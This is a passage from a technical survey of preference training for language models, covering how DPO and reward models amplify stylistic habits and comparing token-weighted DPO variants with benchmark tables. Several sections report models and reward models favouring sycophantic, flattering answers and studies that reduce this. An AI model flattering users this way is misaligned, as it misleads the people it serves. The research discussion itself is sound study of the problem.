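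On average, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons. For the reward models, disagreement exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% on list structure. Both the reward models and people strongly preferred lists, so a strong preference for a style doesn't by itself show that a reward model is wrong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Jargon is the better example of amplification because the reward models' preference for it was much stronger than this slight imbalance in the training pairs. The reward models could also have inherited some of that preference from the language models they started from.

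To correct the biases, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the better one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy.

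We would expect this slight worsening from the toy count. The new pairs contain the feature only in rejected responses, so they push the reward model away from it whether or not the model overvalued it before. The original reward models favored lists about as often as people did, and favored sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did. Also including pairs with the feature only in the chosen response might avoid this overcorrection. The experiment changed only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy's writing would change.

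Flattery can accumulate like formatting because it often consists of a few stock phrases, such as telling the user that they are "absolutely right". A dataset labeled by the commercial models would reward flattery much more often than one labeled by people, because the models preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of comparisons, while people preferred it about half the time.

Preference training can also reduce sycophancy. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models for Chinese-language therapy conversations with autistic children, where praise for a wrong answer can reinforce the mistake. Because the sycophantic part of a response is often short, they created 912 training pairs in which the two responses differed by small edits. GPT-4.1 judged 58.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) to be free of sycophancy after SFT, and 86.8% after DPO.

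DPO also had the side effects of lengthening the average answer from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens and raising the rate of repeated four-token sequences from 1.0% to 4.1%. Lai and colleagues attribute this partly to unnecessary changes to the words that the chosen and rejected responses share. The length of the training responses may also have contributed. The chosen responses averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8, which pushes a model toward continuing. Consistent with this, DPO made the model less likely to stop at the end of the reference answers.

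### Why "delve"?

Single words can also spread. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, compared biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024. They identified 21 words, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses", that had become much more common for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human authors did.

The researchers first looked for causes other than preference training. The words were far less common in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text is an unlikely source, although the training data are secret. The words also weren't especially common in any one variety of English, which counts against the popular idea that "delve" comes from the dialect of the people who rate responses.

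They also measured how uncertain two versions of Llama 2 (2023) were when reading abstracts. The base version was slightly more uncertain about ChatGPT's abstracts than about human ones (1.633 versus 1.616), while the chat version was less uncertain about ChatGPT's (0.886 versus 1.051). This suggests that the preference for such text arises after pretraining, but the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and preference training because the chat version had gone through both. A first experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to react against "delve" itself.

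Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B (2024) the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to continue. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version's text to 124.9 in the tuned version's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The second increase is a rough estimate because 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in the base version's text. Of the 814 words that the tuned version used significantly more often than the base version, 813 were also more common in its text than in the human originals.

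Next they tested whether raters prefer these words. They selected 30 pairs of machine-written abstracts that were similar in length and content but differed in how many of these words they contained. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, from countries where companies often hire raters. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% favored the abstract with more of these words.

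The evidence for this preference is weaker than it appears. A chi-square test gives p < 0.01, but it assumes the ratings are independent, even though each person rated up to 20 of the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that accounts for repeated ratings. It estimates the share at 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2, but this score tests whether the share differs from zero. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the z-score for a difference from an even split is only about 1.5, which could easily be due to chance.

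Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the increase. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the preferred text by 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. Repeated rounds of training, a smaller β or raters with stronger preferences could explain the larger increase.

The word "nuanced" is also a problem for the explanation. It had the largest relative increase, but raters preferred the abstract with more of the overused words only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Raters may have come to recognize the word as typical of AI. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

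### Goblins in ChatGPT

Developers can compare a verbal habit directly with the rewards they used in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses did.

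OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without these creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with the words higher. Developers had applied this reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the prompt.

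That similarity is consistent with shared parameters. Multiplying a rare word's probability by some factor is almost the same as adding a constant to its logit, so equal proportional growth suggests that training raised the word's logit by about the same amount in both settings. For example, if training moved the output vector of "goblin" toward a direction common to many hidden states, the word would become more likely with or without the prompt.

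Supervised data then helped preserve the habit, because later training reused responses the models had written. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the training data. It doesn't report a run that changed only the reward, so the evidence for the reward's role comes from timing and correlation.

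### Comparing base and aligned models

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared the token predictions of base models with those of the same models after SFT and reinforcement learning. At most positions, the base and trained models ranked the same token first. The differences were mainly in stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and were larger near the start of a response. Where the models differed, the trained model's top token was usually among the base model's top five.

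Counting changed positions can understate the effect of training, because one changed token, such as an opening list marker, can redirect the whole answer. Style tokens may also stand out because they occur where several continuations are acceptable, so a small change in the logits can change which token ranks highest. Such a change is less likely to alter a date to which both models assign high probability.

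The concentration on early tokens doesn't hold for all recent safety training. The 2023 comparison also combines SFT with preference training, so it can't show which stage changed the style.

### Supervised data, judges' taste or token-level credit?

If supervised examples are responsible for a style, it should already be present after SFT. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2 (2024) tended to put section titles in bold and give longer replies to greetings such as "Hi" only after DPO, so SFT alone doesn't explain these habits.

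Xiao and Aranguri also identified preference pairs that might be responsible for these habits. For each pair, they computed the difference between the SFT model's average internal activations on the chosen and rejected responses, then compared that difference with the change in the model's own answers. The habits matched particular groups of pairs. But a pair whose chosen response has bold titles will resemble a change toward bold titles whether or not it caused that change. Retraining without those pairs would test whether they caused it, but Xiao and Aranguri ran that test only for a different behavior.

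A model can go through DPO without acquiring a habit that people associate with chatbots. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted uses of a "not X, but Y" construction in Mandarin. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. Twelve open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including base, SFT and DPO versions, used it between 0 and 1.4 times, and ten of them stayed below 0.5. The commercial models may differ from the open ones in size, data and every stage of training, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause of the habit.

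The best evidence that judges' preferences spread formatting is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which adding a few pairs changed a reward model's preferences. The starting model and the training method stayed the same, so the added labels must have caused the change. Their result with the baseline reward model suggests that token-level credit spreads formatting, because lists became more common even though the reward model had almost no preference about list markers. Confirming this would require checking whether the responses it selected contained more lists than those it rejected. PPO also increased formatting, so the effect doesn't depend on DPO applying the same factor to every token.

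A more direct test would train two policies on the same labeled pairs, with the gradient factor on list markers set to zero in one. If lists spread equally in both, the markers' own gradients would not be the cause. In a third run, developers could edit the pairs so that lists were equally common in chosen and rejected responses. If lists then stopped spreading, the imbalance in the original data would be responsible, even if the judge had never preferred lists for their own sake.

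## Methods that weight tokens differently

In standard DPO, all tokens of a response have the same factor, whether they state the deciding fact or only format the answer. Many variants try to direct more of the update to the tokens that matter by giving each token its own weight. They replace DPO's margin with a weighted sum:

m = β Σₜ c⁺ₜ ℓ⁺ₜ − β Σₜ c⁻ₜ ℓ⁻ₜ.

Here ℓₜ is the log-ratio of token t, and cₜ is its weight. In DPO, every weight is 1. Temporal-decay DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO also have this form, with weights that depend on position or length.

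If the weights stay constant during an update, the direction of the training step is

−∇L = βσ(−m) [ Σₜ c⁺ₜ ∇log π(y⁺ₜ | …) − Σₜ c⁻ₜ ∇log π(y⁻ₜ | …) ].

A token's weight directly scales the factor on that token's gradient, and it changes the factor on every other token in the pair through the margin m. In the trained Apollo pair, with β = 0.1, lowering the weight of the closing phrase about the astronauts to 0.2 reduces the margin from 0.45 to 0.35. The factor on the closing phrase drops from 0.039 to 0.008, while the factor on the deciding digit rises slightly, to 0.041.

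Multiplying all the weights by the same number has the same effect as changing β. A fair comparison with DPO therefore has to keep the average weight at 1 or try several values of β for DPO.

### When the partition functions no longer cancel

DPO's loss follows exactly from the goal of earning a high reward without moving far from the reference model. Unequal weights usually break that derivation. For the best policy, β times a token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in value, r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). With equal weights, the intermediate values cancel when we add up the tokens. With unequal weights, each one leaves a remainder:

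(cₜ₋₁ − cₜ) V(sₜ).

Each value is β times the logarithm of a partition function, which depends on everything the model could write next. After the first token where they differ, the two responses have different prefixes, so their remainders don't cancel either.

The values still cancel in one case, when the KL penalty's coefficient β(s) depends only on the prompt and the text so far. The same derivation then gives β(sₜ)ℓₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Temporal decay meets this condition because its weights depend only on position. Weights that depend on the token itself do not meet it, nor do weights that differ between the chosen and rejected responses at the same prefix. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own weights have this problem and describe their loss as a surrogate.

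Zhao and colleagues, in their work on Se-DPO, solve a separate problem at each position and leave out the value of later text. The reward of a token is then

rₜ = βₜ ℓₜ + βₜ log Zₜ,

where βₜ is the strength of the penalty at that position and Zₜ is the partition function. They drop the last term and call the result an approximation. They also keep the average weight in each response at 1, so the error can't grow through a general increase in the weights.

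However, their formula implies a weight of βₜ/β relative to DPO, but they define it as the inverse, β/βₜ. They therefore interpret a large weight as a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, when their formula makes it a stronger one. The loss can still be useful for emphasizing certain tokens, but it doesn't follow from the objective they start with.

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that justifies dropping the partition functions. For each pair, the leftover terms add up to a constant that doesn't depend on the policy being trained. Since σ always increases with its input, adding this constant to the margin doesn't change which of two policies fits that pair better.

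This is true for a single pair, but training minimizes the average loss over many pairs, and the constant affects how much each pair counts. With β = 0.1, adding a constant of 2 to the margin lowers a pair's starting weight from 0.05 to 0.012. R-DPO's length penalty is also a constant for each pair, and it changes the length of the trained model's answers. Dropping the partition functions can therefore change which policy training finds.

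### Token rewards from another model

TGDPO takes its weights from a model that has already gone through DPO. First, developers train an ordinary DPO model and compute its reward r̂ₜ for every token in the preference data, which is β times the token's log-ratio. They then train a new model with these weights:

c⁺ₜ = 1 + α r̂ₜ for chosen tokens, c⁻ₜ = 1 − α r̂ₜ for rejected tokens.

In the Apollo pair, the correct 9 had a log-ratio of +0.8 and the wrong 8 had −2.5. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, their weights are 1.04 and 1.125. A chosen token with a negative reward gets a weight below 1. Zhu and colleagues say that training then lowers the token's probability, but a positive weight only weakens the update that raises it.

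The experiments with TGDPO used three chat models from 2024. Each model generated five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model selected the best and the worst. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the PairRM reward model and default settings for both methods, TGDPO had a win rate of 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.7% for DPO, and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.4%. When training continued until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 30.7%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

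These results are surprising because the formula leaves the weights so close to 1. In the main PairRM experiment, α was 0.5 and the token rewards used β = 0.01. Even a token with a log-ratio of −10 would have a weight of only 1.05 in a rejected response. Adjustments this small seem insufficient to explain such different behavior, so other differences between the training runs may have contributed.

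Zhu and colleagues also tried token rewards from a weaker DPO model, which had a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2. TGDPO still reached 42.8%, and its Arena-Hard score didn't change. They conclude that the method is robust to the quality of the token rewards. The result could also mean that the particular weights hardly matter. Randomly shuffling the weights among tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

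In TIS-DPO (2024), a token's weight depends on how its probability differs between two other models, one that favors good responses and one that favors bad ones. According to Dutulescu and colleagues, developers can create these models with prompts or train them separately, for example by running DPO once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed.

T-REG, from Zhou and colleagues, gets token rewards from the model being trained, without a second model. It gives the model a response and asks for a better version in one prompt and a worse version in another. If the model assigns a token a probability of 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.2 under the second, the log of the ratio is about +1.1, which counts in the token's favor. T-REG then adds a term to the loss that encourages the model to distribute its implicit reward across tokens in a similar way to these token rewards.

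### Choosing a subset of tokens

ConfPO and SePO choose which tokens to train on, which amounts to weights of 1 and 0.

ConfPO, from Yoon and colleagues, trains only on the tokens whose probability is below the response's average. In the earlier example of a response with 80 predictable tokens and 20 less predictable ones, it drops the 80, which receive only about 10% of the total push in DPO. ConfPO therefore further concentrates training on the tokens that DPO already pushes most. In rejected responses, it also keeps the improbable tokens, which cause the squeezing effect when training pushes their probability down further.

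SePO, from Yang and colleagues, uses estimated rewards to choose which tokens to train on. It trains a DPO model as a scorer, ranks the tokens by their log-ratios, and then trains the policy only on the highest-scoring tokens from the chosen response and the lowest-scoring tokens from the rejected response.

This choice depends on the scorer's reference model. If that model was already almost certain of the correct digit, the digit's log-ratio can't rise far above zero, so SePO will probably leave the digit out even if it decided the judge's preference. That does little harm if the policy is equally confident, since the digit would receive only a small update. But if the policy is less certain than the scorer's reference model, training skips a token the policy still needs to learn.

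### Weights that change during training

The token rewards of a DPO model keep shifting during training, so weights from an early checkpoint can become outdated. Se-DPO recomputes the weights at every step:

1. It computes each token's implicit reward and the entropy of the reference model's prediction at that position.
2. For the first 4% of training steps, it gives every token a weight of 1, as in DPO.
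3. After that, a small network with 16 hidden units turns the absolute size of the reward and the entropy into a positive weight.
4. It divides the weights by their average over the response and uses them in the loss, which trains the network together with the policy.

The two inputs come from modeling each implicit reward as a true reward plus independent noise. Let |r*ₜ| be the size of the true reward and σₜ² the variance of the noise. For a fixed total Σₜ cₜ|r*ₜ|, the margin has the least noise when each weight cₜ is proportional to |r*ₜ|/σₜ². Suppose two tokens have true rewards of 0.3 and 0.1. If their noise has the same variance, their weights, scaled to average 1, are 1.5 and 0.5. If the first token's variance is six times the second's, the weights become 0.67 and 1.33.

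The network won't necessarily learn this rule, because it is trained on the preference loss. It can lower that loss by giving more weight to tokens whose rewards already separate the two responses, even if the policy doesn't improve.

Zhao and colleagues used the same starting models and kinds of preference data as Zhu and colleagues. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with pairs selected by the reward model ArmoRM. "Static weights" is a version of Se-DPO that computes the weights only once, after the first 4% of training.

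| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | – | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 38.2% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| SimPO | 37.0% | 41.2% | 28.1% | 7.8 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.1% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Static weights | 41.2% | – | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 47.4% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 21% longer than DPO's, but length explains little of its gain. Its lead over DPO is 9.8 points before the length correction and 9.2 after.

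On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10, Se-DPO scored 1.3 points lower than DPO. With PairRM's pairs, it scored 7.4, compared with 8.0 for DPO. In that setting, Se-DPO scored above 9 in writing, role-play, STEM and humanities, but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in math. Zhao and colleagues attribute its lower average to the last three categories.

Other details of the comparison make it hard to attribute the gains to better weights. The scores for the starting model, DPO, SimPO and TGDPO match those in Zhu and colleagues' paper to the last digit. If Zhao and colleagues took them from that paper, differences in training code or evaluation could account for part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues also report no control with random weights.

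The version with static weights is a poor test of whether weights need to change during training. It fixes the weights after 4% of training, when the learning rate is still rising and the policy has hardly changed, so the token rewards contain little information. A stronger control would take the weights from a finished DPO model.

The timing of the switch to unequal weights also had inconsistent effects. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Zhao and colleagues tried four lengths for the initial period:

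| Share of training with equal weights | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 22.1% |
| 4% (default) | 32.6% | 28.8% |
| 20% | 31.5% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 25.2% |

After the length correction, using Se-DPO's weights for half of training worked about as well as using them for nearly all of it. On Arena-Hard, two of the four versions scored below DPO's 23.2%, and the large gain depends on the default setting. Zhao and colleagues explain that a brief initial period lets training stabilize, while a long one reduces the benefit of updating the weights. If so, the score should be lower at 50% than at 20%, but it was higher.

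### Weights based on gradient agreement

Some tokens in a rejected response are correct, and lowering their probability can make the chosen response less probable too. GAW-PO reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resemble that of the chosen response. With weights on the rejected tokens, the change in the chosen log-probability becomes

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ ηw( ‖g⁺‖² − Σₜ cₜ⟨g⁺, g⁻ₜ⟩ ),

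where g⁻ₜ is the gradient of rejected token t and the rest of the notation is the same as for gradient entanglement. A token with a positive inner product holds the chosen response back, so the method gives it a smaller weight.

Dutulescu and colleagues compute the weights once, before training. They do this in a smaller set of parameters, an adapter attached to the frozen SFT model, because separate gradients for all the parameters would be too expensive. The procedure has four steps:

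1. Add up the gradients of the chosen response's tokens. Each token is first divided by 2(1 − p), so that surprising tokens don't dominate the sum.
2. Average these sums over all pairs in the dataset.
3. For each rejected token, compute the inner product of its gradient with the sum for its own pair and with the average for the dataset, and keep the larger value, sₜ.
4. Set the weight to cₜ = σ(−sₜ / max|s|), where the maximum is over the tokens of that rejected response.

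Suppose three rejected tokens have scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4, which give them weights of 0.27, 0.45 and 0.60. If the scores equal the inner products in the formula for the chosen response, the sum that holds that response back falls from 0.80 in DPO to 0.12. Giving all three tokens the average of these weights would reduce the sum only to 0.35.

The last step produces weights only between 0.27 and 0.73, because the scaled score is always between −1 and 1. Dutulescu and colleagues give the wider range of 0 to 1. GAW-PO therefore weakens the penalty on every rejected token, including the wrong ones. The average weight was 0.489, so the method roughly halves the rejected side of the loss. *DPO-Shift* also weakens the rejected side, but it applies one factor to the whole response.

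The SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct (2025) was trained on about 209,000 pairs from that model's preference data. Across 11 benchmarks in math, reasoning, coding and question answering, GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO. Summed over the benchmarks, the net gain was about 10.7 points, with 4.4 coming from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 3.4 from LiveCodeBench. GAW-PO scored 3.5 points lower than DPO on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

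In this comparison, GAW-PO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times the rate for DPO. When Dutulescu and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for both, the methods performed similarly at the higher values of β. The gain of 0.97 points could therefore come partly or entirely from the difference in learning rate.

The methods differed more clearly at low values of β. DPO did best at about 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, while GAW-PO had its best average, 47.82, at 0.002. With such a small β, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach 500 before the margin reaches 1. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of rejected text for a very long time, and halving the rejected side limits the damage this causes.

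Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls at β = 0.002 to test whether the choice of tokens matters. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. They also tried a version of GAW-PO that replaces the dataset average with averages for two clusters of pairs.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ | Average of the other ten |
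|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 | 45.1 |
| GAW-PO with two clusters | 46.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| Uniform | 45.7 | 62.4 | 44.1 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 43.5 |

Uniform weights prevent the collapse, so much of the benefit comes from a weaker penalty on rejected text. GAW-PO scores 2.1 points higher than uniform weights, but more than half of that difference comes from HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. The two-cluster version, which also bases its weights on gradients, scores almost as badly there as uniform weights. On the other ten benchmarks, both gradient-based versions score about one point higher than uniform weights, which is better evidence that the choice of tokens helps.

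The random control is harsher than necessary because its weights vary more than GAW-PO's. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights among the tokens of each response would preserve their average and spread. Calculating GAW-PO's weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although developers can reuse the weights for later runs on the same data.

### When the important tokens are known

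Developers know in advance which fields matter in a structured record. Fodeh and colleagues train models to label messages between patients and health care providers. Each record contains a code, a more specific sub-code and the passage that supports them. The brackets, quotation marks and field names around these are the same in every record.

They describe two forms of TAB-PO. One gives more weight to tokens in the code, sub-code and passage fields. The other leaves DPO's margin unweighted and adds a separate term, which they call a barrier:

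barrier = −(λ/N) Σ log π(y⁺ₜ | …),

where the sum runs over the N chosen tokens whose probability is below a threshold τ. This raises the factor on those tokens from w to w + λ/N. With w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and four such tokens, their factor rises to 0.075. Once a token's probability reaches the threshold, the extra push stops. The barrier thus selects tokens by probability, as ConfPO does, but applies only to the chosen response and leaves the ordinary DPO update in place.

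Fodeh and colleagues tested TAB-PO on their medical messages and on SciERC, a dataset for extracting entities and relations from scientific text. With Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the sub-code F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 74.5 after SFT, 75.8 after DPO and 80.6 after TAB-PO. For relations in SciERC, the scores were 50.6, 51.1 and 56.6. Across six models and all measures, TAB-PO beat the best of six other methods in 39 of 42 comparisons.

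The other methods may not all have had suitable settings. On the medical messages, IPO reduced the same model's F1 score for codes from 79.1 to 12.8, which looks more like failed training than a weakness in how IPO assigns credit to tokens. However, TAB-PO also beat DPO, whose training was stable. TAB-PO's scores fell when Fodeh and colleagues set the threshold too high or too low, which suggests that it matters how many tokens get the extra push.

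Measurements also showed that TAB-PO shifted the gradient toward the fields that determine whether a record is correct and away from brackets and other formatting. This is direct evidence that the method changes token credit as intended. It is possible because the format of the records identifies the important tokens, whereas nothing marks them in advance in an ordinary chat response.

### Changing the objective

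TDPO (2024) changes the objective without changing the weights on the log-ratios. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, restate it, the method scores each token by its advantage:

Aₜ = β ℓₜ + β KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the divergence taken over the next token at that position.

The divergence replaces the partition function, which would be much harder to compute. Summing the advantages gives DPO's margin, plus β times the total divergence along the chosen response, minus β times the total along the rejected one.

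The effect on the logits is simple. The gradient of the divergence is p − p_ref, where p_ref lists the reference model's probabilities. Adding it to DPO's e_v − p gives

±w(e_v − p_ref).

At the start of training, this push is the same as DPO's. If a rejected token's probability then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, DPO's push on its logit grows from 0.5w to 0.9w, but TDPO's stays at 0.5w. This basic form of TDPO therefore doesn't push harder on a rejected token as it becomes less probable. If a chosen token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, DPO's push falls to 0.1w, while TDPO's again stays at 0.5w.

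Nguyen and colleagues change the preference model itself. In their method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), the Bradley-Terry model compares the two responses position by position. The probability that the chosen token at position t beats the rejected token at the same position is

σ( S(s⁺ₜ, y⁺ₜ) − S(s⁻ₜ, y⁻ₜ) ),

where S is either the token's Q-value or its advantage. The two tokens follow different prefixes, so the comparison needs a correction for the value of each prefix. One version of TBPO trains a small network to predict the logarithm of each partition function. The other uses the divergence from TDPO's formula, which it estimates from the policy and the reference model.

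The loss is an average over positions, up to the length of the shorter response. Nguyen and colleagues allow a family of loss functions. With DPO's logistic function, a separate factor scales the update at each position, βσ(−mₜ)/T, where mₜ is the margin at that position and T is the number of positions. Unlike in DPO, a large margin from an early difference in wording therefore doesn't weaken the update on a later mistake.

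This approach is weak because it assumes that every token in the chosen response should beat the token at the same position in the rejected one. If one answer begins "The Moon" and the other "On the Sun", TBPO compares "The" with "On" and "Moon" with "the", although no judge made these comparisons. The method also multiplies the probabilities at each position to get the preference between whole responses. If a judge were indifferent at each of ten positions, each response would win with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, although the two probabilities should add up to one.

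Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimizing their loss leads to the best policy at every prefix if their token-level preference model is correct. Comparisons of whole responses can't confirm that assumption, because many different token rewards predict the same preferences.

The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and math for Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024), both trained on versions of UltraFeedback.

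| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO, Q-values | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO, advantages | 60.7 | 70.5 |

TBPO also had the highest length-controlled win rates on 200 prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, and its answers were shorter than those of the other methods. They may be shorter because TBPO ignores every token beyond the length of the shorter response, as LD-DPO does at its strongest setting. That can shorten a model's answers without assigning credit to individual tokens more accurately.

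### Reruns and direct tests

A method's original claims can be checked against scores from researchers testing a rival method. TIS-DPO beat DPO by 0.4 and 0.6 points in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments and by 0.3 points in Dutulescu and colleagues'. TDPO trailed DPO by 0.9 points on Mistral 7B but led by 1.7 on Llama 3 8B. TI-DPO, which weights tokens partly by how strongly the output depends on them, scored 0.1 points below DPO on Olmo 3. These gains are small, but the researchers may have put less effort into tuning other people's methods.

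Higher benchmark scores also don't show that a method found the right tokens. Zhou and colleagues' experiments give stronger evidence because they compare two sources of token rewards. The rewards from T-REG's prompts gave better results than DPO's own token rewards, so the source seems to matter, unless the difference comes from how each version uses the rewards in the loss.

Dutulescu and colleagues show the token weights in three rejected responses. In an answer about chemistry, "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. In an invented drug combination, the first piece of a gene's name has a high weight and the piece that completes it has a low one. Zhao and colleagues report that in code, Se-DPO tends to give variable names more weight than comment markers. These patterns are plausible, but neither paper measures how often its weights identify errors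 that people have marked.

### Preferences between steps

Step-level methods reduce this uncertainty by using more precise labels. For a wrong solution to a math problem, Step-DPO finds the first incorrect step, keeps the correct steps before it, and samples a correct continuation from the same point. The preference pair then contains only the correct and incorrect versions of that step. The earlier steps are part of the prompt, so DPO doesn't penalize them.

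This method gives zero weight to every token outside the disputed step. If two complete solutions have 300 tokens each and the disputed steps have 20 each, the update covers 40 tokens instead of 600. The credit is coarser than with a separate weight for each token, but it is based on a person or judge model examining the solution to find the first error. This takes extra work, as does generating new continuations from the model. The method also requires identifiable steps, which many chat responses don't have.
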